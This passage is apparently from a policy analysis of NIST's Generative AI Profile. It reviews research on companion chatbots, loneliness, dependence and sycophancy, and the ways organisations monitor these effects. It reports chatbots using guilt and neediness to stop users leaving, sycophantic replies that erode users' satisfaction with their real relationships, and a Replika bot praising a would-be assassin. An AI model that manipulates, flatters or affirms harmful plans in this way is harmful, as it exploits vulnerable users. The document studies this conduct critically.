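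### Do chatbots relieve loneliness?

Short-term relief from loneliness is the benefit with the most experimental support. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured how lonely people felt before and after various activities. Talking to an AI companion helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a second experiment, a companion reduced loneliness consistently over a week. Participants underestimated how much it would help. Feeling heard seemed to be the main reason for the relief, and mattered more than how well the chatbot kept up a conversation.

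A longer trial was less encouraging. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes an experiment with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely afterwards. Sam did no better than the journal, although it expressed more empathy than the human partners and left students in a less negative mood than journaling did. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests the students missed the chance to support somebody in return.

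The comparison was not quite even. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the students in the human pairs had met briefly face to face, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier chats. Students also have plenty of people around them, and the researchers think a companion could do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person.

The two sets of results may not conflict. De Freitas and colleagues measured how people felt around the time of a conversation, while the students in Li's study answered general questions about their social lives after two weeks. Talking to a chatbot can make someone feel less lonely for an evening without giving them more friends.

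Some studies have found broader benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a six-week study in which college students who received a companion designed for wellness reported better emotional and general well-being than students who did not. This result suggests that a companion's purpose matters. It is also a reason not to treat all attachment to chatbots as a symptom.

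### Does attachment turn into dependence?

Kirk and colleagues tested this most directly, by varying how much a chatbot seemed to want a relationship. They made five versions of the language model Llama 3.1 using a steering vector, a mathematical adjustment to a model's internal activity that strengthens or weakens a trait. The coldest version was formal and distant. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed personal interest in the user. Each participant talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

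People with the relationship-seeking versions rated their sadness when conversations ended 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and their sense of being understood 10 points higher. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, this is good evidence that design causes attachment. At the end of the trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did.

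Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, and the warmest put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 existing models on the same scale, and placed the typical model of 2025 between the unadjusted Llama and the moderately warm version. Commercial chatbots may therefore be approaching the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

Kirk and colleagues then looked for an early sign of dependence that psychologists know from research on addiction, when a person wants something more while liking it less. The warm versions were 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, while sadness at parting grew. About 23% of participants showed this combination of falling enjoyment and rising sadness. To express how much the warm versions added, the researchers used the "number needed to harm", a measure from epidemiology:

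NNH = 1 / (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₁ is the share of people who show the pattern with a relationship-seeking chatbot, and p₀ is the share with a relationship-avoiding one. The result was 23, which means a difference of about 4 percentage points (1/23). When people also talked about emotional subjects instead of politics, the result fell to 11, a difference of about 9 points.

The word "harm" in the measure's name is a little strong here. People in this group did not necessarily struggle to do without the chatbot, and sadness rose mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. The warm versions were also more novel at first. If enjoyment fell only because it started high, some people would fit the pattern without needing the chatbot any more than before.

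After four weeks, the warm versions had made no measurable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or to social health, which covered loneliness and social ties. People who discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This may be because the political discussions helped. Participants who had them improved compared with a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, while those who discussed emotional subjects did not. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the single session or the full month.

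The second study by OpenAI and MIT, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), measured dependence with a questionnaire. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. After the first week, dependence was low, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

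People who spent more time with the chatbot finished the month more dependent on it (a regression coefficient of 0.10), a little lonelier (0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4) and less sociable (−0.05 on a scale from 0 to 5). Participants chose how long to chat, so the link with loneliness may only show that lonelier people chat more, not that ChatGPT makes people lonelier. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but there was no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the time of year, was responsible.

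In the randomised comparisons, both voices were associated with less dependence and less loneliness than text at equal amounts of use. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than conversations on freely chosen topics, but with less dependence. These results are evidence against the idea that a more human-like chatbot or a more intimate subject always creates more dependence.

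Even these comparisons can mislead, because the chatbot's format can affect how long people chat. The engaging voice led people to chat for 6.2 minutes a day on average, compared with 4.4 for text. If a researcher compares only people who chatted for six minutes a day, the text users will be unusually keen, while the voice users will be typical. Text can then appear to cause more dependence even if it does not. The simplest remedy is to compare everyone who received a voice with everyone who received text, however long they chatted.

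### What happens to relationships with other people?

Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Most of them had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had none. By the end, users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Users of the sycophantic chatbot spent just as much time with other people.

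The reason may be that people compare the chatbot with the people they know. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. With the sycophantic chatbot the gap was only 0.13, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. After using a chatbot that never questions their account of an argument, people may find it harder to talk to a spouse who does. However, the researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, which made a difference more likely. People felt better immediately after talking to the sycophantic version than after talking to the others, but over the three weeks it made no measurable difference to their emotional well-being.

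In the newest experiment, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked 625 regular ChatGPT users from using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and reported more in-person contact. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

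Few of these people were using ChatGPT as a friend. For 84% of them, productivity was the most frequent use, and only 3% of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said afterwards that they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking AI. If the result holds up, chatbots can make people slightly lonelier by replacing small everyday exchanges, even without attachment. That harm fits none of the five outcomes in NIST's definition very well. It isn't emotional entanglement, and if the chatbot's answers are good, it isn't over-reliance.

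There are reasons to be cautious about these results. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The two-week group could earn $80 for complying, while the one-day group earned about $6. If the people who left the one-day group were mostly contented, the group would look lonelier than it was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but could correct only for differences they measured. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and may have made a special effort to see people. The most dependent users probably did not take part, because everyone had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

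Studies of companion apps point in the same direction but cannot establish the cause. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more a year later. In the second survey, heavier users tended to spend less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people tended to have lower well-being. The indirect link from chatbot use to lower well-being through reduced contact was very weak, at −0.02 in standardised units. Because that survey measured use, contact and well-being at the same time, the study could not show which came first. For example, someone who had just lost a partner would score badly on contact and well-being, and might then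 turn to the app.

### Companions that resist a goodbye

If developers earn more when users stay longer, they have a motive to make leaving difficult. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged a few messages and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes used guilt, neediness or other emotional pressure to keep the user there. The rate ranged from 14% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31%. The sixth app, Flourish, which a public benefit corporation runs for users' mental wellness, never used such pressure.

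The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with one of six replies chosen at random, and participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
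| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Grabbing the user's arm (in words) | 1.59 | 63 |
| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea that the companion needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than a polite farewell did. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained many of the extra messages after the other replies. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed, and the most guilt-inducing plea was the least effective. About three-quarters of the people who answered a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

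Spending an extra minute with an unfamiliar chatbot falls far short of dependence, but guilt might work much better on someone who has talked to the same companion for a year. In real conversations with other chatbots, people were also more likely to say goodbye the longer they had been chatting, so the most involved users would get these replies most often.

The audit does not prove that any company planned the replies. A language model trained on fiction might produce a clinging farewell by imitation when it plays a character that a user invented. Flourish's record shows that a developer can avoid such replies, whatever causes them. In another experiment, the tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to quit the app, especially when the language was coercive or needy. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to drop the coercive or needy replies, but less reason to drop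 the hint, which kept people longest and annoyed few of them.

### Who is most at risk?

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with limited social networks who sought emotional support from companion chatbots had lower well-being. Fang and colleagues found that participants became lonelier if they attached easily to others or tended to avoid their own emotions. Participants who had used companion chatbots before the trial became more dependent on ChatGPT during it.

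Most of this evidence is weak. Fang and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and when researchers check many traits against several outcomes, some will match by chance. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a more careful test, specified in advance, and found that sycophancy did not have larger effects on people with weaker social ties. The amount of use is not a reliable predictor either. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the benefit of giving up AI was unrelated to how long people had used it each day, though it was larger for people with older accounts. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion users, found no direct link between session length and loneliness. Compulsive use and neuroticism were better predictors.

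It is also unclear which age group is more vulnerable. Younger adults in Kirk and colleagues' sample were more likely to seek emotional support from AI, but in Fang and colleagues' trial, older participants became more dependent than younger ones. There is even less evidence on teenagers, because the main trials recruited adults. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support.

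The same product may affect people in different ways. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, concludes that a companion intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it, for better or worse. Interviews cannot test that idea, but if it is true, it would help explain why average effects are so small. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) also describes effects that vary with age, attachment style and patterns of use.

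### Why is the cause so hard to establish?

Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more, which can make even a helpful product look harmful. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 people are lonely, that 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the others become heavy users of a chatbot, and that the chatbot has no effect on anyone. About 43% of the heavy users would then be lonely, compared with 16% of everyone else.

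| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Everyone else | 140 | 720 | 16% |

In a survey, heavy users would be more than twice as likely to be lonely as everyone else. If the chatbot ended the loneliness of ten heavy users, the lonely share of that group would fall to 36%. That is still more than twice the share among everyone else, so the survey would still seem to show harm.

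Surveying the same people repeatedly gives some evidence of whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who used chatbots more for company later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but their use did not predict further loss of connection. Both could be happening at once, but Folk and Dunn warn against strong conclusions. A third factor, such as a divorce, could raise both loneliness and chatbot use at different speeds.

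Randomised trials avoid the problem of selection, but they have had trouble reaching the people of most concern. In Fang and colleagues' trial, the heaviest tenth of users was about 98 people, or roughly 11 for each of the nine combinations of voice and topic. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 1,558 did not complete the study, and their outcomes over the month are unknown. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a chatbot lowered emotional health by one standard deviation in 2% of users and had no effect on the rest, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, which is well within the margin of error in Kirk and colleagues' trial, one of the largest.

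The trials are also short. Findings from four weeks of brief conversations with a chatbot a researcher chose may not apply to someone who has talked every night for two years with a character they designed.

Nearly all the outcomes are self-reported, and self-reports can differ from behaviour. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, some people gave up AI for two weeks. Two weeks after the experiment ended, they said they were using it much less than the other participants, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in recorded use was not significant. People may also misreport their loneliness or their evenings with friends, particularly if they can guess what the researchers hope to find.

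### What would a better experiment look like?

To separate cause from selection, researchers would need to recruit people who already use companions heavily, as well as isolated people who have never tried one, and leave the amount of use partly to chance. They could pay a random half of the heavy users to cut down. Not everyone would comply, but the payment would still create a difference in use that had nothing to do with how lonely people were at the start. The effect of each daily minute is then roughly:

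effect per minute = (L₁ − L₀) / (M₁ − M₀)

L₁ and M₁ are the average loneliness and daily minutes of the people offered payment, and L₀ and M₀ are the averages for the rest. If those offered payment average 20 minutes a day and score 2.1 for loneliness, while the rest average 40 minutes and score 2.2, each daily minute adds 0.1/20, or 0.005 points. The calculation assumes that the payment affects loneliness only through app use. The result applies only to people who cut down because of the money, which may again leave out the most dependent.

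Such a trial should last at least six months and record use from the app's logs. It could check participants' accounts of their social lives, for instance by asking a friend or relative. The researchers should decide beforehand which groups they expect to be vulnerable, and recruit enough people in each to detect a serious harm. A comparison group that did something else, such as texting with a partner as in Li's study, would show whether the chatbot is better or worse than what people might realistically do instead.

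Taking a companion away could cause distress, as it did among Replika users when the developer removed erotic features. In a study, an abrupt ban would therefore mix the effect of losing a companion with the effect of having one, and could seriously harm someone who depends on it. Gradual reduction, with clinical support and a right to stop, would be safer and easier to interpret. For isolated people who are new to companions, researchers could use a waiting list, giving half of them the app immediately and the rest six months later.

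## What does the Profile tell organisations to do, and would it work?

In the Profile, NIST suggests 212 actions and tags 58 of them, about 27%, with Human-AI Configuration. Most of the 58 are sensible management, but an organisation could carry out nearly all of them without learning whether its users trust its system too much or have come to depend on it. Few of the Profile's actions deal with users' feelings, and one of those is about withdrawing a system that users are attached to.

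### The 58 actions

Many of the actions have several parts, so sorting them takes some judgement. The table counts each action once, under its main request.

| What NIST asks for | Actions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from users and other outsiders | 16 | Give users a way to send feedback, with instructions (GV-3.2-004) |
| Testing and evaluation | 10 | Observe the system in real-world scenarios (MS-4.2-002) |
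| Content provenance | 8 | Check whether users understand where content came from (MP-3.4-001) |
| Incidents and outside suppliers | 7 | Review the response after an incident (GV-1.5-002) |
| Staff, roles and oversight | 6 | Adjust roles over the life of a large system (GV-3.2-002) |
| Information for users and others | 5 | Share transparency reports (MG-4.1-005) |
| Configurations, interfaces and attachment | 4 | Record human-like features of an interface (MS-2.5-004) |
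| Protection of people in research | 2 | Let participants withdraw their consent (MS-2.2-003) |

Content provenance is the origin and history of a piece of content, such as whether a picture came from a camera or an image generator. It has little to do with loneliness or deference, yet NIST lists twice as many actions on it under the Human-AI Configuration tag as on configurations, interfaces and attachment.

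The way NIST wrote the Profile explains this. It consulted a public working group that dealt with only four subjects: governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST states that the suggested actions "primarily address these considerations" and that it may add others later. The list of risks was not limited to those subjects. NIST therefore had a risk drawn largely from psychology and remedies drawn largely from document tracking, testing and incident response, and it seems to have matched them as well as it could.

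Some of the actions fit the risk only loosely. The only one of the 58 that mentions well-being (MS-2.6-001) is about workers who see violent or sexually explicit material while they train or maintain a system. In another (MS-3.3-002), NIST asks for studies of how users perceive AI content and "how they may act upon the information presented". This could lead to a good study of over-reliance, but the action is mainly about content and its provenance, so a company could easily carry it out as a survey about labels on pictures.

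General procedures can still help. A hospital that collects feedback and reviews its incidents may discover that doctors are copying false summaries into patients' records. But such procedures tend to find problems that somebody notices and reports, and a person who defers to a machine usually hasn't noticed anything wrong. The 58 actions are also not meant to be complete, since NIST notes that the advice in the AI RMF and its Playbook still applies.

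### Reliance at work

NIST doesn't mention automation bias in any of the 212 actions, although it says in section 2.7 that automation bias makes other risks worse. The actions refer to over-reliance twice, once on third-party data and once on quantitative metrics. The second reference is in MP-1.1-003, where NIST also asks organisations to plan for the cognitive biases of people who design and use AI systems. Its examples are confirmation bias, funding bias and groupthink.

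In MS-4.2-004, the action most relevant to over-reliance, NIST asks organisations to record cases where human operators override a system's decisions, much as it had proposed in Appendix C of the AI RMF. The only cause of overrides it asks them to look for is a problem with content provenance. NIST tags the action only with Information Integrity, so an insurer that searches the tables for Human-AI Configuration will not find it.

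A count of overrides would not be enough anyway. Suppose an insurer's system drafts 1,000 claim decisions, of which 50 are wrong, and two employees review the same drafts. Ines overrides exactly the 50 wrong ones. Tom also overrides 50, but only five of those are wrong, so he lets 45 bad decisions through and replaces 45 good ones with bad ones. Both have an override rate of 5%. To tell them apart, the insurer would need an expert to check a random sample of the drafts each of them accepted. In samples of 200, the expert would find about nine errors among Tom's and none among Ines's. Where real errors are rare, the insurer could plant deliberate ones, as the researchers in Pakistan did with doctors.

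NIST comes closest to this in MP-3.4-005, where it asks organisations to "continually monitor and track the outcomes of human-GAI configurations" ("GAI" means generative AI). This is a good target, because testing the person and the system separately would not show how well they work together. But NIST does not specify which outcomes to track, for how long or against what comparison. The insurer could follow the action by tracking only how fast its employees worked, and Tom might then look as good as Ines.

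Acceptable-use policies, the subject of GV-3.2-003, also suit a workplace best. The insurer could forbid its staff to reject a claim solely on the basis of the system's output, and discipline anyone who did. In an appendix, NIST recommends such policies for "formal human-AI teaming settings". In GV-3.2-003, it extends them to chatbots and asks for criteria for the queries an application should refuse. Refusals can stop a chatbot from recommending a dose of medicine, but they do little about dependence, which can develop through many harmless messages about someone's day.

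A policy also needs enforcement. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller et al., 2026) quotes a practitioner who said that many organisations do not monitor whether people adapt their models to produce child sexual abuse material. Organisations that do not monitor for abuse this serious are unlikely to notice when an employee stops reading the drafts he approves.

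### Risk tiers

Organisations often sort their systems into risk tiers, which determine how much scrutiny each one receives. In GV-1.3-001, NIST lists nine factors to consider when setting the tiers. One is "psychological impacts to humans", with anthropomorphism, algorithmic aversion and emotional entanglement as examples. These are three of the five outcomes in the Human-AI Configuration category, and no other action names as many. Yet NIST tagged the action with six other risks, including chemical weapons and obscene content, and left out Human-AI Configuration, which looks like an oversight.

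This is unfortunate because the tier can determine whether anybody examines the psychological risks at all. A company might require a psychologist's review and a long trial for its top tier, but only a short checklist for its bottom tier. NIST does not specify how severe a psychological impact must be to move a system to a higher tier, so the company would have to decide.

A product's label is a poor guide to its risk. People seek emotional support from general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps, so a company that puts its companion app in the top tier and its assistant in the bottom one could overlook most of the people at risk.

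It would be better to set the tier by how people use each product, and to revise it when that use changes. In MP-4.1-008, NIST suggests warning systems that detect when people use a system in a new domain where earlier assumptions may no longer hold. Such a warning system could flag an assistant that people have started to use as a companion, but NIST did not tag this action with the Human-AI Configuration category either.

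The 58 actions also don't include deciding how much harm would make an organisation stop. Elsewhere NIST suggests minimum thresholds for approving a launch (GV-1.3-002), a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risks (GV-1.3-007) and criteria for switching a system off (MG-2.4-004), but it tags these with other risks, such as confabulation and information security. A developer that finds its users becoming more dependent therefore gets plenty of advice on collecting feedback about the problem, but none on when to act.

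### Human-like interfaces and disclosure

In MS-2.5-004, NIST asks organisations to "track and document" anthropomorphic features in their interfaces. Its examples are human images, mentions of human feelings and "cyborg imagery or motifs". This short list omits voice, memory and invented life histories, which seem to belong on it more than pictures of cyborgs do.

A developer could carry out this action fairly cheaply, for example by running several hundred multi-turn tests before each release and counting how often the new version claims to have missed the user. Whether a lower count would help anyone depends on which behaviours the developer counts. Given the experiments on warmth and relationship-seeking, expressions of need or affection seem more important to track than pictures or a cheerful tone.

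The action also covers only record-keeping. NIST does not ask the developer to remove any feature, test its effects on users or show the results to anyone outside. A company that profits from users' attachment could therefore follow the action by recording the features that cause it, without changing any of them.

NIST is even more tentative about disclosure. Under MP-5.1-003, organisations should "consider" telling users, "in relevant contexts", that they are dealing with generative AI, taking into account the purpose, the audience, the size of the risk and how often to repeat the notice. *NIST AI RMF Generative AI Use Case Profiles*, a page by Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, quotes a firmer instruction: "Disclose use of GAI to end users". That wording apparently comes from the draft Profile.

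Even the firmer version would mainly help people who might otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person, such as customers on a helpline. It would do little to reduce over-reliance, because a reader who knows that a machine wrote a summary still doesn't know whether that summary is wrong.

### Retiring a system that people are attached to

Emotional entanglement appears in only one of the 58 actions, GV-1.7-002, where NIST lists what organisations should consider when they decommission a system. The list starts with data retention and ends with "Users' emotional entanglement with GAI functions". In MG-2.4-001, a useful companion, NIST asks for a plan to tell the people affected why a system is being withdrawn, what they can use instead and whom they can contact.

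Two withdrawals show what these actions could have meant in practice. In the first, in early February 2023, about 17 months before NIST published the final Profile, Luka, the company behind Replika, stopped its companions from taking part in erotic role play and gave users no warning. Partners that users had talked to for months or years now changed the subject. Many users wrote that their companion had become somebody else, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February.

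*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, used the change to study users' attachment to their companions. Users who felt their companion had lost its identity tended to mourn it and value the new version less, and experiments supported this link. People who post in a forum after an unwelcome change are probably more upset than most, so the research is better evidence of what the loss was like than of how many people felt it.

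Replika never went offline, so if Luka had read GV-1.7-002 as advice about shutting down whole systems, it could have concluded that the action did not apply. NIST's word "functions" allows a wider reading, and this case supports it, because users can lose a companion while the app keeps running.

The second case involved a general-purpose assistant. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. Users campaigned online under the slogan "#keep4o", and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on, and promised plenty of notice if the company ever retired GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Only paying customers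 could choose the model, however, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could still be several hundred thousand people.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai analysed social media posts from the 2025 protest and found two kinds of loss. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, while others had treated it as a companion. Lai also concluded that taking away people's choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. Campaign posts cannot show how common either loss was among all users, or how long the distress lasted.

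Read literally, GV-1.7-002 would have required almost nothing of OpenAI. A company has to "consider" entanglement, and one that discussed it for five minutes and changed nothing would have done so. Read more seriously, and together with MG-2.4-001, the two actions would have required OpenAI to:

- estimate how many people were attached to GPT-4o before removing it, which it could have attempted with the classifiers that Phang and colleagues had used on ChatGPT conversations months earlier;
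- announce a date and a reason, and keep the old and new models available side by side for a while;
- offer alternatives, and a human contact for people in distress;
- check afterwards how those people were doing.

OpenAI came closer to this in 2026, when it gave 15 days' notice, explained its reasons and pointed users to settings that made newer models warmer. Whether 15 days is "plenty" is debatable, especially for someone who had talked to the model every day for a year.

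It is unclear how much notice is best. Notice gives people time to say goodbye, but the late rise in sadness in Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that a long farewell might prolong distress rather than reduce it. A company could test this by randomly assigning users to two or eight weeks' notice and asking both groups how they feel a month after the withdrawal.

NIST offers no guidance on whether users' attachment to a system is a reason to keep it, retire it slowly or retire it sooner. If a model encourages dependence, its most dependent users will probably protest most, so a company that simply follows the protests will keep the products it has most reason to change. Bringing back GPT-4o relieved some people's distress and prolonged their attachment. It was good for them only if the attachment was doing them no harm, and a company cannot tell that from the protests.

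A developer cannot fully retire a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can run a copy. A participant in one of Rao and colleagues' workshops described such models as "impossible to retract". This protects users from suddenly losing a companion, but it also prevents the developer from withdrawing a harmful one.

### Could an organisation measure success?

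For each of these six actions, it is much easier to prove that an organisation did something than to prove that it helped.

| Action | Evidence that the organisation did it | Evidence that it helped |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological impacts in risk tiers (GV-1.3-001) | A tier for each system, with reasons | Less harm once a product gets closer scrutiny |
| Entanglement at retirement (GV-1.7-002) | A plan that predates the withdrawal | Less lasting distress than after an abrupt withdrawal |
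| Acceptable-use policies (GV-3.2-003) | A written policy | Fewer bad decisions |
| Outcomes of configurations (MP-3.4-005) | A monitoring system | Better results than the person or the system achieves alone |
| Disclosure (MP-5.1-003) | A notice on the screen | Fewer users who mistake the system for a person |
| Anthropomorphic features (MS-2.5-004) | A log of features | Less misplaced trust or dependence after a feature is removed |

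Nearly everything in the right-hand column requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. An insurer can make this comparison for claims decisions, where an expert can eventually establish the right answer, but even NIST's staff found the methods lacking for attachment.

For AI 800-4, Rao and colleagues collected practitioners' views at three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI systems after their release. They sorted monitoring into six kinds, two of which are relevant to this category. Human factors monitoring covers how people interact with a system, and large-scale impacts monitoring covers whether the system promotes "human flourishing". AI 800-4 catalogues reported difficulties and does not test any method, but it was written with the people who would have to do the monitoring.

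Human factors had more gaps than any other kind. They also made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues interpret as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them. One participant asked how to monitor "dark design patterns" such as sycophancy and anthropomorphism. Less than a year earlier, NIST had advised organisations to track anthropomorphic features, but evidently without making clear how to do so. Another participant asked how to record changes in users' behaviour after they have used a system for some time. A company would need such records to detect growing trust or dependence.

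Participants also wanted to know who was using a system, since the stakes are different for children or for people in elder care. This is hard to find out without collecting information that identifies users. A companion app that scans conversations for signs of loneliness might protect vulnerable users, but it would also read their most private messages.

Feedback, the largest group among the 58 actions, can be an unreliable measure of harm. One participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys, or answer them only when they are unhappy. Suppose an app with 10,000 users harms 200 of them, or 2%. If a fifth of the harmed users answer a survey and only 2% of the others do, 40 of the 236 replies will report harm, or 17%. But people who depend on a companion may not consider themselves harmed. If only one of the 200 reports harm, the figure will be about 0.5% of replies.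 The company cannot tell from the replies alone whether its figure is far too high or far too low.

Feedback can even mislead a company. In MG-4.1-003, NIST suggests evaluating the use of sentiment analysis, in which software judges whether people's comments are positive or negative. A developer that relied on such comments could easily choose a sycophantic chatbot, despite the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found on users' satisfaction with their social lives.

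Incident reports are also a poor fit for this category. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work on the question of how reporting systems can capture harm that spreads across thousands of people and may be invisible in any one of them. If AI assistants make people only slightly lonelier, as Zhao and colleagues' experiment suggests, few people would notice the change, let alone report it.

NIST is still developing its advice on incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a NIST bulletin that uses the government's new term "super intelligence" for AI, announces a report on a workshop held in May with more than 400 participants. The incidents it covers are cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions". That description could include a suicide after a chatbot's bad advice, but it would be much harder to apply to a user who slowly withdraws from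 her friends while the product works as its makers intended.

Large-scale impacts monitoring should cover her case, but there are no settled measures of whether AI benefits people. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's summary of AI 800-4, lists this among the main gaps and invites comments on how NIST could help. There is no agreement on which existing questionnaires to use in a live product, how often to use them, or how large a change should count as a problem.

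Unlike outside researchers, a developer can vary its own product. It could, for instance, give a new memory feature to a random half of the users who agree to take part. Rao and colleagues found that cost, competition and the burden of getting studies approved discourage such work. Companies have a further reason not to run trials voluntarily, because a trial might show that a profitable feature does harm.

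NIST's evaluation programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), uses a method that could help measure what a person and a system do together. NIST launched it in 2024 to study what happens when people use AI applications, as well as how well the underlying models score. It combines model testing, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and field testing, in which people use an application under more ordinary conditions.

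ARIA's pilot, however, had only three tasks, which were discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals for people with particular needs, and helping with travel. The meal-planning task could reveal over-reliance if the testers recorded whether people followed a faulty plan, such as one that overlooked an allergy. None of the tasks gives people much reason to become attached to the application, so the pilot's results cannot show whether NIST's advice on emotional entanglement works.

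### Has the revision of the AI RMF changed the category?

NIST had not yet published a revised version of the Profile by early December 2026, so the definition of Human-AI Configuration and the 58 actions are unchanged since July 2024.

The White House's instruction on diversity could still affect the category indirectly, because NIST arranged the Profile's actions under the subcategories of the AI RMF. One subcategory, Map 1.2, calls for teams that "reflect demographic diversity", and both of its actions have the Human-AI Configuration tag. In one of them (MP-1.2-002), NIST asks organisations to verify that participants in feedback exercises represent the system's actual users. It would be a loss if the revisers cut this action along with its heading, because teenagers and isolated people may react to a chatbot differently from the adults who usually volunteer for tests, and a company has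 to recruit them to find out.

In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a different profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The operators it is intended for face problems close to those Bainbridge described in control rooms, and to the original meaning of "human-AI configuration" in the AI RMF.

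## Did the Profile foresee later harms from companion chatbots and assistants?

NIST published the Profile, with its sentence on emotional entanglement, three months before the first widely reported lawsuit over a teenager's attachment to a chatbot. Researchers, journalists and an Italian regulator had described much the same danger before NIST did, often in more detail.

### What was public before July 2024

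In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected that the app did not check users' ages and could harm children and emotionally fragile people.

A month later, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations, largely about climate change, with a character named Eliza on the companion app Chai. His widow said he would still be alive if not for those conversations. The chat logs record what the character wrote to him, but he was already very anxious before he began using the app, and nobody can know what he would have done otherwise.

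In October 2023, a London court sentenced Jaswant Singh Chail to nine years for breaking into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion chatbot. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. The judge concluded that Chail had become psychotic, which makes this an early case of a chatbot affirming a user's delusions.

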